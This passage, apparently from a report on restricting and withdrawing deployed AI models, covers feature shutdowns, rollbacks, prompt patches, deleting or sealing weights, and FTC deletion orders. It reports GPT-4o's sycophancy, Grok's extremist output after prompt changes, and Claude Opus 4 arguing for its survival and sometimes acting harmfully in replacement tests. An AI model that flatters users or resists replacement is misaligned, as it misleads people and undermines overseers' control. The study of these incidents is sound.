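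Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said in October 2026 that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted revealing images of real people on the separate Grok service in January. But Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States still got such images from the chatbot at the end of January. SpaceXAI later also blocked pornographic images for British internet addresses.

Restricting image generation doesn't remove existing images. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's website months after xAI's promises, and the company removed them only after inquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

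### Google's broader pause

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google announced its return on 28 August, just over six months after the pause, and offered it first to paying users in English.

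A ban on generating any images of people is far easier to check than a ban on undressing real people without consent, because any picture with a person in it breaks the rule. But it also stops someone from generating people to illustrate a children's story. xAI could have used a similar block in the first week of January, keeping landscapes and logos available while it built narrower filters. Google's experience suggests that a temporary block can last much longer than the developer expects.

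### Doubao and Qwen remove custom companions

In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba removed a whole feature from Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most widely used chatbots, instead of trying to filter its output. The feature had let people create agents with a fixed name, personality and way of speaking. Some were tutors or assistants. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars among the most popular.

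In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. The rules were due to take effect on 15 July. They forbid content that fosters unhealthy emotional dependence or provokes extreme emotions in minors. Providers must have identity checks for minors and systems to prevent addiction, and they may not train future models on sensitive conversations. Workplace assistants, customer service bots and educational tools are exempt if they avoid sustained emotional interaction.

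ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) gives the dates that the companies announced.

| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Told users | 3 July | 4 July |
| User-created agents go offline | 15 July | 10 July |
| Notice | 12 days | 6 days |
| Old conversations | Viewable in the app until 15 October | Lost with the feature |

ByteDance told Doubao's users only that it was adjusting the product's functions, but Chinese state media confirmed that the company made the removals to comply with the rules. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June.

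The companies went further than the rules seem to require, since a custom tutor that avoids emotional interaction would be exempt. They may have found it too hard to tell which agents qualified, because a user can call an agent a maths tutor and then regularly talk to it about a divorce. Removing the feature avoids having to decide, but it also removes the tutors that only teach maths.

Advance notice was appropriate here, but it would not have been for Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that a researcher counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok's account over one day in early January. At that rate, twelve days' notice would have allowed about 1.9 million more. Emotional dependence, by contrast, develops slowly, and suddenly removing a companion could itself hurt someone who relies on it. One user of the Chinese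 agents described them as long-standing emotional support and complained that there was no easy way to export conversations. Doubao kept old conversations accessible for three months, which at least gave people time to copy them by hand.

It is less clear how much companionship the removals ended. ByteDance's notice sent Doubao users to a separate companion app, and the underlying models stayed in service. A custom agent is largely a saved description that the app supplies in each conversation. Users who kept that text might be able to paste it into an ordinary chat and get a similar character back, unless the companies also trained the model or added filters to prevent this. The removals did take away the stored history and the convenience of a saved agent.

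### Checking that a feature is off

After switching off a feature, a developer should try to use it from ordinary accounts outside the developer's own network. These tests should use requests that worked before the restriction, because otherwise a refusal might only mean that the request had never worked.

1. **Every app.** The tester repeats the requests on the website, on each phone system, and in any other product that contains the model, with free and paid accounts and from several countries. On Grok, this would have found the "Edit image" button within minutes.
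2. **The API.** Hiding a button in an app doesn't stop a customer's program from sending the same request. The tester should send it directly, including under older model names, and repeat the test on copies run by cloud providers.
3. **Older clients.** People who haven't updated an app may still have the button, and sessions that began before the change may still have the tool. The server should reject both. The tester can install last month's version of the app and keep an old session open to find out.
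4. **Equivalent routes.** If the developer has blocked still images, the tester asks for video. If it has removed search, the tester asks the model to download a page with code. The requests should also vary the language, the clothing and the sex of the person. The Dutch charity wrote its successful prompt in Dutch.

To check that a web tool has been removed, a tester can put a random code on a new web page and ask the model to read it. If the code appears in the answer, the model still has some route to the web. If the model answers with a different code, it has made one up. The developer can also check its server logs, which should show no use of the tool after the cut-off.

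Classifiers and trained refusals need many more tests, because they fail only some of the time. If a model refuses n independent requests in a row, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about:

3 / n

The approximation works well for large n. After 300 refusals in a row, up to about 1 per cent of similar requests might still succeed. After 20, the exact figure is about 14 per cent, and Euronews's single refusal rules out almost nothing. Testing six routes with free and paid accounts in two countries means 24 combinations, or 7,200 requests at 300 each. A program sending 50 a minute could finish in under two and a half hours, but someone would still have to check the pictures.

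The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. xAI could have tested three hundred requests for bikinis without learning whether requests for leotards would get through. The developer should therefore add to the test set each new bypass that users report, and rerun the whole set whenever it updates the model, the filters or an app.

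## Rolling back to an earlier version and patching the system prompt

When an update makes a model flatter its users or praise Hitler, the developer can restore the previous version, or keep the new one and change its system prompt. Switching off a feature doesn't help if the fault affects everything the model writes. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all had to reverse changes since April 2025, and their accounts show roughly how well rollbacks and prompt changes work.

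### How a rollback works

Developers commonly save each finished version of a model as a snapshot, a fixed set of weights that customers can request by name. They may also offer an alias, a name that points to the current snapshot. If the Lisbon traveller's app requests the alias, it switches versions whenever the developer redirects the alias. If it requests a snapshot, it stays on that version until the travel firm changes it. People who use a chat app also usually get each update without choosing it.

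To roll back, the developer points the alias at the earlier snapshot. Customers who request the faulty snapshot by name keep getting it unless the developer also withdraws it or answers their requests with a different version. Those customers may object to either, since they probably chose a specific snapshot to avoid unexpected changes.

The switch is quick if some servers still run the earlier version. Otherwise engineers have to load it onto groups of chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 groups and the developer can spare 50 at a time without slowing the service. If each batch takes an hour to finish its current answers, load the old weights and pass a few tests, the rollback takes 20 hours. Working in stages also lets engineers stop if the old version has problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company takes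 a similar precaution with new releases, deploying them first to small "canary" groups.

Some conversations may stay on the faulty version after most traffic has moved to the earlier one. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means follow-up messages tend to reach the server that handled the first one. A developer with similar routing may have to move those conversations deliberately.

Engineers then have to clear the intermediate calculations that servers stored while running the new version, because the old weights can't use them. Servers store these calculations to avoid reprocessing a long conversation with every message. The text of the conversation also remains, and an older model that reads twenty flattering replies in it may continue in the same tone, so some users might see no improvement until they start a new chat.

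A developer that rolls back a model may also need to roll back its settings, because settings are tuned for a particular model. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a test in which the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3 per cent, so rolling back to Opus 4.6 without changing the prompt would not have fixed the drop.

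### Why a prompt patch is faster and weaker

A patch to the system prompt can take effect almost immediately, since nobody has to load weights. It is weaker than a rollback because the new instruction can conflict with what the model learnt in training, other lines of the prompt, or what the user writes.

xAI's edits to Grok give a rough idea of how far a prompt can move a model. The New York Times tested Grok repeatedly on political questions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of them, mostly through simple prompt changes, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. On abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left.

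A patch also doesn't reach apps like the Lisbon traveller's, whose makers write their own prompts. Even in the developer's own product, users may be able to remove the patch. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in its programming tool Codex, staff noticed that the model kept putting goblins into its metaphors. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* points out that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) then included a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Removing the goblin instruction is harmless, but a prompt that users can edit is a poor place for a restriction meant to stop them from doing something dangerous.

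### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI used a system prompt patch and a rollback together on GPT-4o, which it served in ChatGPT to 500 million people a week. It began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

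OpenAI attributed the change to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

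Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But other tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the result clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it.

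A trial with a few users is much better at catching faults that annoy people than faults they enjoy. The measures OpenAI used to judge such trials included the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the flattery. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over worrying behaviour even when trial results look good.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it had to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that every free user was back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow, hopefully that day, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported.

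The 24-hour figure leaves out the wait between Sunday and Monday. Counted from the decision to act, the rollback probably took between one and two days to take effect. The prompt patch served as a stopgap during that wait, much as it did in the invented case of the model giving bad medical advice. OpenAI said the patch was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact" but gave no figures, and the rollback followed too soon for outsiders to learn much about the patch's own effect.

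It is also unclear how much the original prompt contributed. After the patch, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, compared the prompts from before and after the patch, which a hacker had extracted from the model. The older one told the model to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". OpenAI later blamed training and mentioned the prompt only as part of the remedy. Both explanations may be partly right, but if the prompt had been the only cause, correcting it should have been enough.

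### When the prompt causes the fault

A system prompt can be changed quickly, which is useful in an emergency but also lets a bad edit spread. Neowin (2025), citing xAI's statement, reported that somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. It did so even when a user had asked about a picture of a dog.

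xAI restored the previous prompt. It said that whoever made the change had got round its review process, and it promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team working day and night, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Publication makes a secret edit easier to notice, but it doesn't reveal other changes to the model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recalls that xAI had earlier removed instructions protecting Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, and that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer afterwards. Restoring a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour comes back.

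At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code and accidentally restored old Grok instructions that it had stopped using. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the account. They therefore disabled it at about 3 pm, at least three hours after noticing the problem.

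xAI's engineers found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. They blamed three, which told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The last two might look harmless in another chatbot's prompt. On X they led Grok to echo extremists. Undoing the whole update would probably have been quicker than finding the lines, and the engineers could have looked for them afterwards.

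Problems continued after xAI removed the instructions. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme about MechaHitler. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. In mid-July, xAI published a patch that told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis (Willison, 2025). xAI also planned to change the model itself so that it would stop consulting Musk's posts, which is slower but more thorough than patching the prompt.

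Careful testing reduces such mistakes but does not rule them out. Anthropic had tested its word limits for Claude Code for several weeks and seen no drop in performance before it released them on 16 April 2026. It found the 3 per cent drop only when it ran a broader set of tests while investigating users' complaints, and it removed the limits on 20 April. Anthropic was slower to reverse a change to another setting. On 4 March it had reduced how much Claude Code's models reasoned by default, and when users complained, it first tried to make the setting easier to find. It restored the old default on 7 April.

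Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. Those rules suit routine edits, but they would delay an emergency patch. A developer could let two people on duty approve an urgent change together and run the full tests once it is live. That would add little delay and still make it harder for one employee to change the prompt without approval, as somebody did at xAI in May.

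### Faults outside the model

Sometimes the problem is in the systems that run a model, not in its weights or prompt. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three faults of this kind.

| Fault | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long conversations | 5 August | 4–18 September |
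| A wrong setting put stray characters, such as Thai script, into English answers | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden software fault | Late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Restoring older weights would not have fixed any of these problems. A snapshot would not have protected customers either, because it keeps only the weights constant, and the developer can still change the servers and software around them.

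The faults were hard to find because they affected different users at different times. At first, misrouting affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, and two days later the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

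Anthropic began releasing the routing fix on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own platform and Google Cloud, and by 18 September on Amazon Bedrock. The delay on Bedrock mattered little because misrouting there never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. But if the fault had let people get help with a weapon, anyone blocked on Anthropic's platform could have tried Bedrock for another two days.

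### When going back doesn't work

A rollback also restores the old version's weaknesses. Anthropic's third fault came from new code meant to make the choice of words more precise. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper problem. Reverting the code presumably gave up the added precision until they wrote a better fix.

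Losing a security fix could be more serious. If Anthropic restored Fable 5 and its safeguards as they were before the June 2026 order, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would work again. Developers can avoid this by running the old model behind the newest classifiers, though they would still need to test the combination.

A rollback also fails if the old version shares the defect. For example, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's training data.

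OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would have reduced the mentions of goblins but not eliminated them. To get rid of the habit, OpenAI would have had to return to a model older than GPT-5.1 and lose every improvement since. If a dangerous habit spread through several generations in this way, the developer might have to rely on prompt patches and classifiers until it had trained a model without the habit.

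The old version may also be out of service, though this isn't always a serious obstacle because developers often withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but stayed in the API, so OpenAI could probably have restored it quickly. If no server still runs the old version, the developer can restore it only if it kept the weights and has software that still works with them.

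Finally, customers may rely on the new version. Suppose a law firm has put 800,000 tokens of contracts into a conversation with a model that accepts up to a million. If the earlier version accepts only 200,000, the firm's next request will fail. The developer could keep the new version running for customers the fault doesn't affect, but it would then have to run two versions and decide who qualifies.

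### Users who want the old model back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected, and Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some had treated the models they lost as therapists, friends or romantic partners. On 8 August, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers. According to Willison (2025), it was back in the model menu for all paying users by 12 August, and Altman said they would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said that suddenly removing models that people relied on in their work was a mistake, and that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

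Restoring GPT-4o was an easy concession for OpenAI because danger was not the reason it had removed the model. But OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic than its predecessors, and some users wanted GPT-4o back for its warmth. When a model tells people what they want to hear, the people it affects most may object most strongly to a correction.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had announced the retirement 15 days earlier, on 29 January, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). The company had meanwhile made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. The percentage may understate users' attachment to GPT-4o, because OpenAI may have counted free users, who couldn't choose it. Of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 500,000 people.

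Business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The model also stayed in the API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, so people who missed it could look for another company's app that used it.

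## Deleting model weights and proving that they are gone

Deletion is the one restriction that a developer can't lift later. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it still had the weights. If it had deleted them, it could only have trained a new model that resembled the old one.

Deleting the weights adds little in the first hours of an incident, because withdrawing the model already stops the developer's own service. Later, deletion prevents thieves from stealing the weights, the company from quietly using the model again, and anyone from buying it if the company goes bankrupt. Regulators have ordered deletion to stop companies from profiting from models they built with data they had no right to use.

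### Where the copies are

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that serves the model from 1,000 groups of chips has 1,000 full copies in memory, one per group. Cutting power to the servers erases those copies but leaves the ones on the disks from which the servers loaded the weights.

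Backups are harder to erase, because engineers design them to survive deletions. Some may be on tapes in a rarely opened vault. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, so that they don't lose weeks of work if training crashes. The last checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. A checkpoint saved before the model learnt to refuse dangerous requests could do more harm than the version the public used.

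Deletion may also have to cover models derived from the original. Some fine-tuned versions are complete sets of weights with most of the original's abilities, while others are small files of changes that only work with the original. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights but may still have many of its abilities. Deleting one model can also remove another, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, so Anthropic couldn't delete Mythos and keep Fable.

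Cloud companies that host the model have their own copies, which the developer may be unable to erase. A developer that keeps the training data and code can also train a similar model again. Retraining may be acceptable if the fault came from a mistake in training, but not if it came from the data.

### Overwriting, key destruction and proof of erasure

When someone deletes a file, most computers only remove their record of where it is. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives, because they write new data to fresh blocks and can leave old data in areas that the computer can't normally read. *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a paper on the forensic problems these areas cause, says that reading every physical block is the most reliable check but takes too much time and money to recommend in practice.

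A developer can avoid much of that work by encrypting the weights from the start and later destroying the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and destroying it makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including the tapes in the vault. But the chips can only run the model with decrypted weights, and anyone who copied those doesn't need the key. The developer also has to show that nobody kept a copy of the key, which is the same problem as showing that nobody kept a copy of the weights.

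Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed a way to prove that a device has erased its memory without trusting the device. They designed it for small embedded devices, such as sensors, that might contain malicious code. Suppose an inspector knows that a sensor has exactly 100 bits of writable memory.

1. The inspector disconnects the sensor from everything else, so that no other machine can store data for it.
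2. The inspector sends it 100 fresh random bits.
3. When the sensor has received all of them, the inspector asks for them back.
4. The inspector compares the reply with the original.

Random data doesn't compress, so the sensor needs all its memory to hold the new bits and has no room for the old ones. If it kept 10 old bits, it could store only 90 of the new ones and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the other 10 correctly. Hiding a copy of a two-terabyte model would require guessing 16 trillion bits, which would be hopeless. The inspector has to wait before asking for the data, because a sensor that returned each bit as it arrived wouldn't need to store any.

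The same test could work on a large server. If the server had 30 terabytes of storage and a connection that carried 10 gigabytes a second, sending the data would take 50 minutes and returning it another 50. However, the inspector has to know how much storage there really is. A flash drive sold as 1,000 gigabytes might physically hold 1,070. It could pass the test and still contain 70 gigabytes of old data, enough for a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each.

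Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the device that the inspector tested. If an engineer copied the weights to a portable drive last year, every server in the building can pass the test while that copy still exists. If there are 50 copies and the inspector has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 60 per cent.

Recent research on AI hardware could help with the narrower problem of whether an inspector can trust a chip's report about itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building on attestation, a feature that lets a chip produce a signed report on its own state. The early goal is to verify claims about how someone trained a model, such as how much computation they used. An inspector could use similar reports to check that a genuine chip, not a larger machine imitating one, had taken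 the erasure test.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why such reports may be weak evidence. The same chips would run the AI and verify it, and leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack a dedicated security module. Nvidia, Intel and Apple have all had failures in secure boot, the check that a device starts only with approved software. The paper says existing protections may be good enough, but it also considers separate hardware for verification.

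*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests seals and cameras to reveal tampering with chips already in use. Those could show that nobody had opened a server since the inspector sealed it, but not what somebody had copied from it before then. It may be more practical to check that nobody is running the model at scale, because running it that way takes many chips, whereas storing it takes one drive.

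### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

To confirm deletion, regulators have mostly relied on sworn statements instead of technical proof. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required several companies to destroy models they developed with data they had obtained or used improperly.

The first of the four orders below was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The second was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures for face recognition. The third was against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They collected children's data through a weight-loss app. The fourth was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops.

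| Company | Date | Models to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | Any "algorithms or equations" derived from the Facebook data | 10 days after the order took effect |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Any developed with users' biometric data | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo | March 2022 | Any developed with the children's data | 90 days |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Any derived from customers' photos and videos | 45 days |

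Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. Google had earlier paid $170 million over children's data, and Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but neither had to give up the algorithms it had built with the data. A company that keeps its model can still profit from breaking the law if the model brings in more money than the fine.

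Each company had to confirm the destruction in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. None of the deletion clauses required an outside auditor or a technical test. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum did let the agency demand records within 10 days, interview staff who agreed, and pose as a customer. The threat of prosecution should deter an executive from lying, but an honest executive may not know about a copy left on a drive in someone's desk.

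The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica also required a list of everyone with whom the company had shared the data. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute, so there may have been no one left to compile the list. A regulator that wants proof of deletion from a failing company may have to secure the servers before the staff leave.

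The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify every outside recipient of its facial recognition images or models, except government bodies, tell them to delete all of that material, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid could ask its suppliers to delete their copies but couldn't search their computers to check. The order also barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, which stopped it from replacing the deleted system with a new one.

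The wording of these orders could require a developer to destroy a large general-purpose model because of a small part of its training data. Everalbum had to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data, and the order set no minimum share. That is reasonable for a face recognition model built largely from customers' photos. If a developer had trained a chatbot on billions of documents and obtained 1,000 of them unlawfully, the same words would cover the entire chatbot. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, warned companies that such an order could have consequences beyond those of fines and ordinary injunctions.

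The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view it as one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained open. The FTC required no deletion in a settlement it announced the same day with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition.

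Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai nonetheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos. It then told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Because the deletion came after almost 12 years, it may have prevented very little.

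### Copyright claims

US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and some copyright owners argue that this should include models. In its December 2023 lawsuit, The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI and Microsoft models and training data that incorporate its articles. To grant such a request, a court would have to decide that the model itself infringes copyright, not only that the developer copied the articles unlawfully.

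The difference mattered in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued Anthropic over pirated books. The judge ruled in 2025 that fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered training on the books but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that the judge left open whether fair use would cover pirating books solely for training. Because the ruling largely cleared the training, the authors had a much stronger claim over the library than over Claude.

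Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion and kept its models. The court approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, before fees and division among rights holders, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). It leaves other claims open, including those over works not on its list. The deal suggests that authors with a strong case may prefer money to having a model destroyed, which would earn them nothing.

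### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

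Anthropic keeps the weights of old models partly for two practical reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Storing the weights is also cheap, whereas the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with the number of models.

A third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when none were available. If a model behaves this way because replacement looks final, a credible promise to keep its weights might make it less likely to resist. This is plausible, but Anthropic's announcement reports no test of it, and a model may act differently in real use than in an invented scenario.

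The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Deleting a model might then be a wrong that nobody could undo. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but it does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had become attached to it.

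Anthropic has since done more than store one of its models, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app and, by request, through the API. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays, because it had asked in its interview for a way to share its thoughts. The company doesn't promise the same for other models, though its *Model deprecations* says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

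This leaves open what Anthropic should do with a model that proves dangerous. The company's announcement makes no exception for dangerous models, although a court order to destroy the weights would presumably override the promise. If a model tries to avoid shutdown, that strengthens the case for preserving it but also weakens that case, because the model, or a person it had persuaded, could try to recover the stored copy.

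### Delete, keep or seal

The best argument for deletion is that theft, like deletion, cannot be undone. If thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing a model's weights, the chance of theft over ten years is almost 10 per cent. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, even a much smaller chance may be unacceptable.

Deleting the weights destroys evidence that investigators may need. Logs record what a model did, but testing how it would have responded to a slightly different request requires the weights. Engineers can also use them to check whether a new classifier would have stopped the harm. A company facing a lawsuit might want that evidence destroyed, so a regulator shouldn't treat quickly deleting the weights as proof of good faith. If someone has already stolen the weights, deleting the developer's copy would leave the thief better equipped to study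 the model than the developer.

A clause in the FTC's Everalbum order let the company delay destroying material if a government agency asked it to keep the material or a legal duty required it to, for example to safeguard evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and which obligation applied. Once the obligation ended, it had 30 days to destroy the material and swear that it had done so. The clause set no rules for storing the material safely, but safe storage would matter much more for a dangerous model than for Everalbum's.

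A developer could do this by sealing the model. It would encrypt one copy, keep it offline, delete the others, and split the key into five shares, any three of which can unlock the weights. The developer, a court, a regulator and two independent laboratories might hold one share each. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of getting each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to losing the key by accident, since that would also take the loss of at least three shares. The risk would be higher if all five holders used the same faulty software.

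Sealing the weights doesn't deal with hidden copies, and readable weights exist again for a while each time the holders open the store for research. But sealing does give the holders time to decide whether to delete the weights. A model may become less dangerous if freely available models catch up with it and defences improve, while its value as evidence may last for years. The holders could therefore set a date, perhaps when the investigation ends, to choose between deletion and another period of storage.

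For a small model built from stolen photos, the FTC's approach of deleting it within weeks seems better, because there is little to learn from keeping it and the people in the photos have a good reason to want it gone. For a dangerous frontier model, sealing seems the better first step. Sealing would be compatible with Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, although Anthropic could no longer reopen the model on its own.

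## Restricting a model through app stores, cloud marketplaces and resellers

Sealing or deleting a model's weights requires the cooperation of whoever holds them. If a foreign developer ignores a regulator's letters, the regulator may have more success with app stores, cloud marketplaces and resellers, but each of these can block only the access it provides.

| Intermediary | What it can stop | What continues |
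|---|---|---|
| App store | New downloads and updates | Installed apps, the website and the API |
| Cloud marketplace that hosts the model | All use by its own customers | The developer's own service and other clouds |
| Reseller | Use by its own clients | Access bought anywhere else |

### What removal from an app store does

An installed chatbot app sends its requests to the developer's servers, so it keeps working after Apple or Google removes it from the store. People without the app can use the website, and Android users can often install the app from a file. Removal also usually ends updates, so the developer may be unable to fix faults in the app itself for people who still have it.

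If 2 million people have installed a chatbot and another 50,000 install it each week, removing it from app stores for ten weeks stops up to 500,000 people from installing it, but the first 2 million can still use it. Removal is therefore most useful soon after launch, before many people have the app.

### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's chatbot app became popular around the world in January 2025. Regulators in several countries objected to how the company handled personal data, which its service stored in China.

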